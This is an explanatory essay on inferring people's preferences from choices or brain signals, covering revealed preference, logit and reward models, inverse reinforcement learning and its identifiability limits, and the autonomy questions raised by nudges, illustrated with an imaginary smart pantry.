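# Inferring what people want from behaviour or brain signals, and the autonomy costs of acting on it

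## Preferences, nudges and autonomy: the basic ideas

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people want from evidence beyond what they say. Economists study what people choose and buy. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use a record of someone's behaviour to compute a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number for how good that person considers it. Neuroscientists record value signals, brain activity that rises and falls with how much a person values an option. Shops, social media companies and pension planners already act on such inferences. In doing so, they make, or at least shape, decisions that people would otherwise make for themselves. The subject therefore involves both statistics and moral philosophy, including the question of what it takes for people to govern their own lives.

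A preference, in what follows, is a person's ranking of options or outcomes, whether or not it shows in what the person does.

### The smart pantry

An imaginary appliance illustrates most of the difficulties. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a "smart pantry" that records what a household eats and restocks to match. The manufacturer has no hidden motive. It makes money only if customers like the pantry enough, over the long run, to buy another or recommend it to friends.

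In many ways the appliance works. The milk never runs out, and the pantry sometimes supplies a sample of a food the owner had never heard of and turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos and will finish any bag within reach. Before the pantry came, they managed this by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags are emptying fast, so it replaces them with large ones, and then stocks more of those. The owner now eats far more Doritos than they want to. If a researcher asked what the pantry was worth to them, their answer would be somewhere between indifference and asking for it to be taken away.

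The owner's revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from their actual choices, and Doritos are near the top of it. Their stated preference is the ranking they give when asked, and they say they want a few small bags. Their considered preference is what they would choose after careful thought with the information available at the time. Nobody observes it directly, but in this story it probably matches the stated preference. The two can differ because people sometimes give answers that make them look good, or answer without thinking.

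Kleinberg and Mullainathan use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose deliberately and consciously, which is close to considered preferences. They concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. The pantry's data cover only eating, and inferring the owner's state of mind from such data is an example of what they call an inversion problem. One aid they suggest is asking people questions designed to draw out their more deliberate preferences. Surveys cost more than passive tracking, but the results from a small sample can be applied widely. For example, if surveys showed that 50-year-old users deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less, the manufacturer could apply that finding to similar households it had never surveyed.

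Preferences can be hard to infer from behaviour even without sophisticated technology. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want a refill, or may hope that the host will move the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed a refill. To build a model, they have to decide whether to count the wishes of the impulsive self that reaches for the next chip or the forward-looking self that regrets it. They treat the forward-looking self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. This is a reasonable modelling decision, but no observation of the guest could have established it.

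### The gap between the choice made and the considered choice

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put the problem into a compact notation. Let X stand for a person's preferences and circumstances. D(X) is the choice the person actually makes. D∗(X) is the considered choice, the one they would make if they had all the information feasibly accessible at the time, understood the situation fully and thought it through with care. The error is the difference between them:

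ε(X) = D(X) − D∗(X)

Some invented numbers for the pantry make this concrete. Let D be the number of bags of Doritos a person eats in a week.

| Person | Bags eaten, D | Considered choice, D∗ | Error, ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker, aged 50 | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| Athlete, aged 18 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Convalescent who needs to gain weight | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Ludwig and colleagues observe that familiar approaches to other people's decisions differ in what they assume about ε. Someone who relies on revealed preference assumes it is zero, or close enough to zero that nobody should intervene. A pantry run on that assumption sends five bags, five bags and one bag, and does nothing more.

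Nudging, which the next part defines, assumes that everyone errs in the same direction. Here, the designer would assume that people eat too many Doritos and make the bags a little harder to reach. This helps the office worker, slightly inconveniences the athlete, and pushes the convalescent the wrong way. In a softer version, the planner claims to know only that the average error is large and which direction it is in, and accepts that some people will end up worse off. The average in the table is about two thirds of a bag too many, so even this weaker assumption would have little support.

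A recommender system offers people what others like them have chosen. The implicit assumption is that the error averages out to zero once the system has accounted for the features of the person and the choice. If so, people choose correctly apart from some noise, and a good prediction of D can serve as an estimate of D∗. This would hold for 50-year-old office workers if some ate too many Doritos, others ate too few, and the mistakes cancelled out. If most of them eat about four bags too many, the prediction will overestimate D∗ by about four bags, and more data of the same sort will make it more precise without removing that error.

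Ludwig and colleagues object that none of these approaches allows for both considered choices that differ from person to person and systematic errors. Their main example is retirement saving. In a survey they cite of Americans aged 60 to 79, over half wished they had saved more earlier in life, which looks like a systematic error of saving too little. Yet a worker on the verge of eviction may need to save less. They prefer the model of Save More Tomorrow, a scheme in which employees discussed their savings with a financial consultant. Of 315 employees approached in its first trial, 286 wanted this help. No single default would have matched the choices of all those who met the consultant: 28 percent raised their contributions at once, 56 percent chose to start at their next pay rise and 16 percent decided against any increase.

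The obvious difficulty is that D∗ never turns up in the data. Ludwig and colleagues propose an admittedly imperfect test: give a small random sample of users extra information, or a different framing of the same decision, and see who changes their mind. People already at their considered choice should mostly stay put. (So, one might add, should stubborn people.)

They call the considered choice a "reflective equilibrium", a phrase they adapt from the philosopher John Rawls, who used it for moral judgement. They say it does not require omniscience, since a decision can be the right considered choice even if later events, or a later change of taste, make the person regret it. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, objects that a choice may pass every test of reflection when it is made and still look like a mistake when the person is seventy, and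 asks which assessment should anchor a judgement about the person's welfare. The definition used here relies on the assessment at the time of the choice, which makes it easier to apply but does not resolve Nagaraj's objection.

### Nudges and choice architecture

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made "nudge" a technical term. Their book *Nudge* (2008) begins with Carolyn, a fictional director of school food services, who discovers that she can raise or lower consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent just by rearranging the display. Carolyn is a choice architect, someone who organises the context in which other people decide. Choice architecture is the way options are ordered, framed and preset.

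Carolyn could arrange the food to leave the children best off, at random, or for profit. She could also try to give the children what they would have picked on their own, which sounds the most respectful, but what they pick depends on the arrangement, and she has to arrange the food somehow. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, had already concluded that in such cases the customers' true preferences do not formally exist. In their medical example, people are far more likely to accept an operation when told that 90 percent of patients are alive after five years than when told that 10 percent are dead, and doctors are prone to the same effect.

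Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge as any aspect of the choice architecture that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, as is a pantry storing its owner's Doritos on the top shelf behind the rice. Banning junk food, or having the pantry block the order for Doritos, is not a nudge because it takes away an option.

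They add the standard that nudges should make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". This leaves open which of a chooser's judgements counts, and Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, explores the possibilities through invented characters. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his pills, but forgets. His doctor's text messages help him do what he already wanted to do. Sunstein compares this kind of help to a GPS device, which lets the driver choose the destination and is paternalistic only about the route. Ted smokes, wishes he did not, and quits after gruesome pictures appear on cigarette packets.

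The owner of the pantry belongs in the same category as Ted. The economist Robert Sugden had conjectured that people do not commonly admit to self-control problems. Sunstein replies with a quick online poll of about 200 people, 70 percent of whom agreed that they had such a problem. He calls the poll preliminary. The question also began by telling respondents that many people believe they have a self-control problem, which probably raised the share who agreed.

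In the hard case, a default puts Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it and stays. She would also have liked and kept an expensive plan with fuller cover if that had been the default. She is better off as judged by herself either way, so that standard doesn't determine which default is better. Sunstein answers that the planner then has to assess her welfare directly to some extent, although the standard still rules out any default she would dislike.

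Designers can also personalise a nudge by using data about the person to set its goal or form. Ludwig and colleagues stress the difference between the two. They use "precision nudging" to mean finding the treatment that will best move someone in a given direction, without considering whether that direction is right for that person. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses "hypernudge" for personalised nudging that continually updates on a person's behaviour.

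### Following a preference and fixing an outcome

Suppose a household likes carrots, and its pantry keeps delivering them. If the pantry would have delivered Doritos had the household preferred them, it is a preference-tracking system, one whose outcome would have been different had the person's preferences been different. If carrots would have come regardless, for example because a health insurer had fixed the order list in advance, it is an outcome-imposing system. The household could receive the same carrots and be just as satisfied in either case, so telling the two apart requires knowing what a household with other tastes would have received.

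One also has to say which preferences are at issue. The pantry in the original story closely tracks revealed preference, but the owner's considered preference affects its orders only by changing what the owner eats. An owner who ate just as many Doritos and, on careful thought, was happy to do so would have received the same large bags.

Nudges are hard to place in this scheme. Thaler and Sunstein write that choice architects are "not merely trying to track or to implement people's anticipated choices", since they also want to move people towards better lives. But an owner who really wants the Doritos can fetch a stool and reach the top shelf, so the outcome still depends on preference, at least when the preference is strong enough for the owner to make that effort.

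A system may also change the preferences it follows. Preference influence is a change in someone's preferences that would not have happened without the system. Another of Sunstein's characters, Jonathan, enjoyed talking on the phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and now he cannot imagine why anyone would do it. The pantry's free samples may similarly give its owner a taste for food they had never thought of buying. Neither case is sinister, but in both, the influence is part of the reason the person later approves of it.

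### Accounts of autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's own life by acting on motives one endorses, with real options and without control by others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether people's desires are their own, from freedom, which generally concerns whether they can act on those desires. Philosophers disagree about which part of the definition of autonomy matters most.

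The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that, for Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin, people act autonomously when they have a second-order volition, meaning that they want the desire that moves them to be the one they act on. Dworkin later stressed the ability to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. On the earlier view, someone who finishes a bag of snacks while wishing they were not moved by the craving does not act autonomously, but someone who eats just as much and endorses the desire does.

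In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that autonomy depends on a person's situation as well as their will. He holds that an autonomous life requires certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. A pantry that gradually narrowed a household's diet to four products might leave too few options for autonomy, even if the household endorsed every meal.

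Philip Pettit is concerned with power, and he writes about freedom where the others write about autonomy. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that people are unfree to the extent that someone else can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that person never does, as with a slave whose master happens to be kind. On this account, a manufacturer that could change a household's shopping list at will, without answering to anyone, would already have the household in its power, even if every delivery so far had suited them.

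## Theory: computing preferences from choices

To compute a household's preferences from its purchases, a manufacturer must assume something about how the household chooses. The oldest method assumes only that people buy the best basket of goods they can afford. Later methods allow for mistakes and planning, which requires a more detailed account of how people decide. Large language models now predict people's choices with hardly any such account, but they predict what people will do, which is not always what they want.

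### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring a consumer's preferences from purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost no more, they reveal that they like the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, they must like the first more, since they could have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on something extra.

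Suppose a shopper buys only apples and loaves.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 4 loaves | $9 | $6 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 1 loaf | $9 | $6 |

In week 1 the shopper could have bought the second basket and kept $3, so they reveal a preference for the first. In week 2 they reveal the opposite preference. No single ranking of the baskets is consistent with both choices. Perhaps the shopper's tastes changed, or guests came, or they never looked at the prices.

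Contradictions can also run through a longer loop of purchases. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such loops of any length. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines GARP as the condition that there is no sequence of purchases in which each basket is revealed at least as good as the next and the last is revealed strictly better than the first.

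Anyone who always buys the best affordable basket by one fixed ranking will satisfy GARP, provided they would always like a little more of something. Sydney Afriat proved the less obvious converse in 1967. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a utility function, a rule giving each basket a number, that makes every purchase the best the shopper could afford. The function can also be continuous, strictly increasing and concave. Finding it means looking for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each week, roughly the value of an extra dollar that week, such that for every pair of weeks s and t:

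u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × [cost of basket s at week t's prices − cost of basket t at week t's prices]

For the shopper in the table, this gives u(2) ≤ u(1) − 3λ(1) and u(1) ≤ u(2) − 3λ(2). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3[λ(1) + λ(2)], which is impossible when both λs are positive. A computer can run the same check on long shopping records.

The test needs the requirement that more is better. Without it, Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a shopper could be indifferent between all baskets and buy any of them, so no record of purchases could contradict the theory.

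Passing the test may still reveal very little. Suppose the shopper had bought 5 apples and 2 loaves in week 1, and 2 apples and 5 loaves in week 2. Each basket cost $9, and the other would have cost $12. The shopper couldn't afford the other basket in either week, so the purchases satisfy GARP without showing which basket they like more. With both λs set to 1, utilities of 1 and 0 satisfy Afriat's inequalities, and so do utilities of 0 and 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out more generally that many utility functions can fit the same finite data.

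Most real shoppers fail the exact test. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. In an experiment, the same people also made 22 decisions about how to divide tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. In the supermarket, 15.5 percent had no violations of GARP, compared with 28.2 percent in the experiment.

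Most of the violations were small. A common way to measure them is to find the largest fraction to which every budget can be shrunk so that the contradictions disappear. The apple shopper scores 6/9, or about 0.67. The averages in the study were 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but a person's score in one setting did not predict their score in the other. The supermarket average may also overstate how consistent the shoppers were. When the researchers compared each person's record with random reshufflings of their own spending shares, only about 23 percent of people qualified as approximate utility maximisers in the supermarket, against 77 percent in the experiment.

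Even perfectly consistent choices would not show good judgement. The owner of the smart pantry could satisfy GARP while spending every spare dollar on Doritos and regretting it every week.

### Random utility and the logit formula

People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same thing. Random utility models allow for this by giving each option a steady value, v, plus a random term. The person chooses the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing option A is given by the logit formula:

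P(A) = exp(βv(A)) / [sum of exp(βv) over all the available options]

Here β is the person's sensitivity to value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they choose the most valuable option almost every time.

With two options, the odds of choosing A over B are exp(β[v(A) − v(B)]). If someone chooses A 80 percent of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so β[v(A) − v(B)] = ln 4, or about 1.39. Unlike Afriat's test, this measures how strong the preference is, but only multiplied by the sensitivity β. The person might have a sensitivity of 1 and a value gap of 1.39, or a sensitivity of 2 and a gap of about 0.69. These choices therefore can't distinguish someone who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from someone who cares half as much and chooses with twice the precision.

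*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) distinguishes two ways to read the 80 percent. Psychologists such as Duncan Luce treated an individual's choices as probabilistic, so one person might take A four times in five. The economist Daniel McFadden treated each individual's choice as fixed and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about them, so four people in five might always take A and the fifth might never take it. A pantry stocked with 80 percent A and 20 percent B would suit the person who varies, but it would be slightly wrong for four of McFadden's five people and very wrong for the fifth.

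The logit formula is known to overestimate the combined share of similar options. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) uses the example of people choosing between a bicycle and a pony. Suppose half choose each, and the shop then adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour. Presumably half would still want the pony, and the rest would split between the bicycles. But the formula keeps the odds between the pony and the first bicycle at 1 to 1, so it predicts that each option gets a third of the customers, down from half for the pony. McFadden and others developed versions that let similar options share their random terms, but these require more computation.

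### Reward models from human comparisons

AI developers use the two-option logit formula, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, to train systems on human judgements. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well when the reward is the score in a game, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards a graceful backflip.

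Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people watch pairs of one- or two-second clips and say which they preferred. A neural network then learned to assign rewards to the moments in each clip so that the logit formula, applied to the clips' total rewards, predicted the answers. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of such feedback. The researchers adjusted the formula to assume that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, since a rater can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. Without this adjustment, the formula implies that errors almost disappear when one option is much better.

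Developers apply the same procedure to chatbots. In the tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer suggests a polite apology with a new deadline. The other suggests saying you were busy, because professors have to deal with it. If 80 percent of raters preferred the apology, a reward model with β set to 1 would score it about 1.39 higher than the other answer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

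The scores have no natural zero. Values of 1.39 and 0 predict the same judgements as 101.39 and 100, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. The scores also don't show whose preference they describe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when raters differ, fitting one reward function to all of them assumes a way to combine their preferences. If one student in five would rather be blunt, a chatbot trained to maximise the common score will still steer that student towards the apology. Raters also often judge answers to somebody else's question, so the person who asked may have had no say.

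### Inverse reinforcement learning

The methods so far treat each choice on its own, but people often do things they dislike for the sake of what comes later. Someone who walks down a muddy lane every morning may hate mud and love the park at the end of the lane. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, means computing a reward function that would make a whole course of behaviour sensible. Ordinary reinforcement learning works the other way round, starting with a reward function and looking for behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

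Ng and Russell looked for rewards that would make the observed behaviour optimal. This raises a difficulty similar to the one in Afriat's theorem. If every state has the same reward, all behaviour is equally good, so this reward function fits whatever the person does. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a maximum-entropy version, which allows for imperfect choices and gives a definite rule for selecting among the many reward functions that could explain the behaviour.

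Imagine a woman who has three routes to work, all taking 20 minutes. An observer records her choices over 14 days.

| Route | Blocks walked in the park | Days she took it | Days the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streets only | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Edge of the park | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Through the park | 2 | 7 | 8 |

The analyst first decides which features of a route might matter to her. Here the only feature is the number of park blocks, and each one gives an unknown reward θ. The analyst then counts how much of that feature her behaviour contains. She walked 20 park blocks in 14 days, or about 1.43 a day.

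Many sets of probabilities over the three routes would give that average. The analyst picks the set with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads the probability as evenly as the average allows, so as not to build in any pattern that the average does not require. One can show mathematically that these probabilities always have the form

P(route) = exp(θ × park blocks on the route) / [sum of the same expression over all routes]

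This is the logit formula again, with whole routes as the options and the sensitivity absorbed into θ.

The remaining task is to find θ. At θ = 0 the three routes are equally likely and the model predicts an average of 1 park block a day, which is too few. At θ = 1 it predicts about 1.58, which is too many. At θ = ln 2, or about 0.69, each extra park block doubles the probability of a route, so the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the average is 1.43. The model then matches her total of 20 park blocks but not how often she took each route, because it treats the remaining differences as noise. On a real map with millions of routes, an algorithm computes the same averages by working backwards from the destination instead of listing every route.

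Unlike a table of the woman's past routes, a reward function can predict choices she has never faced. If the city opened a fourth 20-minute route with three park blocks, the model would predict that she takes it 8/15 of the time, or about 53 percent.

The prediction depends on the analyst having chosen the right feature. If she goes to the park for a coffee stand on the second block, the number of park blocks only happened to correlate with what she wanted, and the new route might not pass the stand. The analyst also needs the right account of how she plans. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) found mathematically that methods which assume perfectly optimal behaviour are highly sensitive to errors in this account. Methods that use Boltzmann rationality, in which better actions are exponentially more likely, tolerate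 at least moderate errors. The maximum-entropy approach, in the version they analyse, is between the two in sensitivity.

None of these methods is robust to a wrong discount factor, the number that specifies how much less a person cares about later rewards than about immediate ones. Suppose an IRL program assumes that the pantry's owner values next year's rewards as much as tonight's. It will infer from an empty bag of Doritos that they hardly care about their future health, when they may care a good deal but discount the future steeply. Skalse and Abate observe that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

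In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more broadly to all models that assume people choose well apart from some random noise. People's errors are often systematic. For example, their choices depend on how a question is worded, and they misjudge small probabilities in predictable ways. A program that treats all errors as random will count a systematic error as part of what the person wants. One response is to learn people's errors and their preferences together, though behaviour alone cannot always separate the two.

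### Predicting choices with large models

A researcher who only needs to predict what people will do can avoid most of these assumptions. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes economists as searching a small set of prediction rules in which each number has a meaning, such as a person's aversion to risk, and machine-learning algorithms as searching an enormous set for whichever rule fits best. The rule an algorithm finds is usually hard to interpret.

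The best-known recent example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025. They took Llama, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of its training more accurately than existing psychological models did. It also kept some of its accuracy when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure, and when they tested it on new kinds of task.

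Other researchers have tried to simulate particular people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer survey questions as each of them. They reported that it matched people's answers 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time, a simulation that is right 68 percent of the time scores 85 percent.

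A later test was less favourable. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", simulations of individual survey respondents, from detailed data on each person, and compared them with the real people in 19 studies. The twins' answers were about 75 percent accurate, but simulations given only a person's demographic details were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2, although the detailed data did improve it. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If nine people in ten like ice cream, a program that predicts "likes ice cream" for everybody is 90 percent accurate but can't distinguish the people who like it from those who don't.

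A model's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate a crude guess would be and how accurate the best possible prediction would be. Liang describes a measure called completeness, which is the share of the gap between those two that the model closes. If a crude rule is wrong 40 percent of the time, the best possible rule 20 percent and the model 25 percent, the model closes 15 of the 20 points, so its completeness is 75 percent. For some simple laboratory gambles, old economic models with a few parameters are nearly complete, at least when researchers take a flexible algorithm's accuracy as the best possible.

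A model may predict choices very well and still rest on a poor understanding of what people want. In the early 1970s McFadden used logit models to forecast how many people would commute on BART, the rail system then being built around San Francisco. As he recalls in ACCESS Magazine, the official forecast was about 15 percent of work trips and his team's was 6.3 percent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent. But the team had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus once BART was running. McFadden concluded that they were, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons". A planner who used the model to decide whether stations needed car parks could have made a costly mistake.

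A preference should indicate what a person would choose if the options, prices or information changed, and whether they would be glad to get what they chose. A model can predict someone's next purchase from the effects of habit, advertising and the position of goods on a shelf, none of which need be part of what the person wants. Testing a model in altered circumstances, as Binz and colleagues did with Centaur, makes it harder for the model to succeed on habit alone. But they scored Centaur on how well it predicted what people did, including their mistakes.

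Choosing a model for how accurately it predicts behaviour can lead away from a person's considered preference. The office worker eats five bags of Doritos a week but, on reflection, would choose to eat one. If the pantry's manufacturer keeps whichever model best predicts what the worker eats, it will discard a model that correctly put the considered choice at one bag.

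## Theory: why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Even if the pantry's manufacturer knew what a customer would eat in every possible situation, it could not work out what they wanted without also assuming something about how the customer's wants lead to their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

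### Three explanations for the same sweets

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between wants and actions a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, a rule specifying what the person does in each situation. An observer can at best learn π, and hopes to recover R from the equation

p(R) = π

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p makes this equation true. The proof is that one possible planner produces π whatever reward function it receives.

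Suppose someone eats sweets every night, and going without is worth 0 to them.

| Explanation | Reward for eating sweets | How they choose | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational sweet lover | +1 | Take the option with the highest reward | Eat sweets |
| Anti-rational sweet hater | −1 | Take the option with the lowest reward | Eat sweets |
| Creature of habit | Any number | Eat sweets every night, whatever the reward | Eat sweets |

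No experiment on choices could distinguish the sweet hater from the sweet lover, although the hater sounds absurd. The lover values chocolate at +2 and takes it when it is offered. The hater values it at −2 but looks for the worst option, and so takes it too. Reversing both the rewards and the rule for choosing leaves the behaviour unchanged in every situation. The habit can also be as elaborate as necessary, for example "eat sweets, unless there is chocolate".

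A machine designed to help would stock up on sweets for the person who loves them and remove them for the person who hates them. Suppose the right decision is worth +1 to the person and the wrong one −1. Whichever the machine chooses, it may fall 2 points short of the best outcome. Tossing a coin reduces the expected shortfall to 1 point in either case. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, in general, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the behaviour leaves it with at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

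### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the strange explanations are very simple. A program for the creature of habit needs only a description of the behaviour and an instruction to ignore rewards. Adding two minus signs turns any explanation into its reverse. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

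A program that plausibly explains people's behaviour has to separate what they want from the mistakes they make, which takes a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program that corrected for this would need to specify the size of the distortion for each product. A program that treats people as creatures of habit with no goals can leave out this detail, because people who aren't trying to achieve anything can't make mistakes.

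Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the strange explanations are close to the shortest possible, given a reasonable programming language. The claim that plausible explanations are longer is only a conjecture. The shortest way to describe everything a person does might be to describe their wants and their way of planning, and derive the behaviour from those. The program for the creature of habit would then have to contain that description, and would be slightly longer. Even so, the plausible explanation would be shorter by only a few characters, and its reverse would still differ from it by just two minus signs. A physicist can leave a tie between theories unresolved if they make identical predictions, but someone trying to help a person cannot do so when the tied explanations call for opposite actions.

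### The ordinary ambiguity of IRL

This problem goes beyond the ordinary ambiguity of IRL, in which several reward functions fit the behaviour even when the analyst knows how the person plans. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the person's preferences unchanged. Experiments can often resolve the rest. The woman who walks to work through the park may like the park itself or the coffee stand in it, and moving the stand would help show which. But the experiment works only if she heads towards things she likes. If she might be an anti-rational planner, following the stand to a new street would also fit with her hating coffee.

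Without such experiments, estimated rewards can fit a person's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about what she wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial way to estimate rewards by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Suppose a woman exercises on 80 percent of mornings, purely for her health, and hates it. Exercise gets a reward of ln 0.8, or −0.22, and staying in bed gets ln 0.2, or −1.61, so she appears to enjoy exercise more. If she learned that exercising did nothing for her health, she would presumably stop, but these rewards predict that she would continue.

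Better methods can also fail when circumstances change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the standard models of noisy choice leave little ambiguity if one uses the inferred rewards in the environment where the person was observed. In a new environment, the remaining ambiguity can be too large to guarantee good decisions.

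Common biases can also confuse an observer, not just extreme cases such as an anti-rational planner. People with confirmation bias learn more from evidence that favours what they already believe, and researchers often model this as learning more from good results than from bad ones. Suppose a chatbot's user raises their opinion of it by 2 points after each good answer and lowers it by 1 point after each bad one. The user may be biased, or good answers may matter twice as much to them as bad ones. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes the general point that a biased user in one environment can look exactly like an unbiased user in an environment with a different scale of rewards.

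### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

In practice, analysts assume a planner and hope it is roughly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that there is often no guarantee that a small error in this assumption leads to only a small error in the inferred rewards.

An analyst who assumes the wrong discount factor, the weight a person gives to later rewards, can explain that person's choices and still misjudge what they want. Suppose a training course brings someone 895 points of unpleasantness this year and 1,000 points of benefit next year, which they count at 90 percent. The course is worth −895 + 900 = 5 points to them, so they tend to take it. The analyst knows the benefit and correctly infers the 5 points from how consistently the person chooses, but assumes that they count next year at 91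 percent. The analyst therefore puts the unpleasantness at 905, since −905 + 910 = 5. A machine that combined this estimate with the correct discount factor would value the course at −905 + 900 = −5 points and advise against it, even though the person wants it.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite order. They prove that, for the usual models, even the tiniest error about the discount factor or about what the person's actions lead to rules out any guarantee of staying below 0.5, where the two reward functions are almost unrelated. Misjudging how noisily someone chooses does not have this effect, because it only multiplies all the rewards by the same factor.

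Small errors in the record of behaviour can be just as damaging. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time, an error of 0.2 percentage points is enough to make it look as if they prefer coffee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof of this result depends on people who are nearly indifferent, and that such cases may be unusual. All these theorems concern the worst case, and they don't show how often it occurs. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors, but a more accurate model reduced them.

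### Preferences that reverse with time

Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. Hyperbolic discounting fits people's choices better. Its standard form weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + kt), so the reward's value falls steeply at first and more slowly later. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with the example of joining a gym, where k is 1. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30 and going home 0.

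| When the person does the sum | Buying | Exercising | Benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before buying the membership | −1 | −16/2 = −8 | 30/3 = 10 | +1 |
| After buying it | Already paid | −16 | 30/2 = 15 | −1 |

Before buying the membership, the person prefers buying it and exercising to going home. Once they have bought it, they would rather go home. A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive one buys the membership and then goes home, while a sophisticated one expects the reversal and never buys it. So the same reward function leads to three kinds of behaviour, depending on how the person deals with the reversal.

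Inferring rewards from behaviour is harder still. Skalse and Abate prove that, for noisy versions of all three types, unlimited data will generally not determine the rewards well enough to identify the best policy under a different form of discounting. This holds even if the analyst knows the person's type and exactly how they discount.

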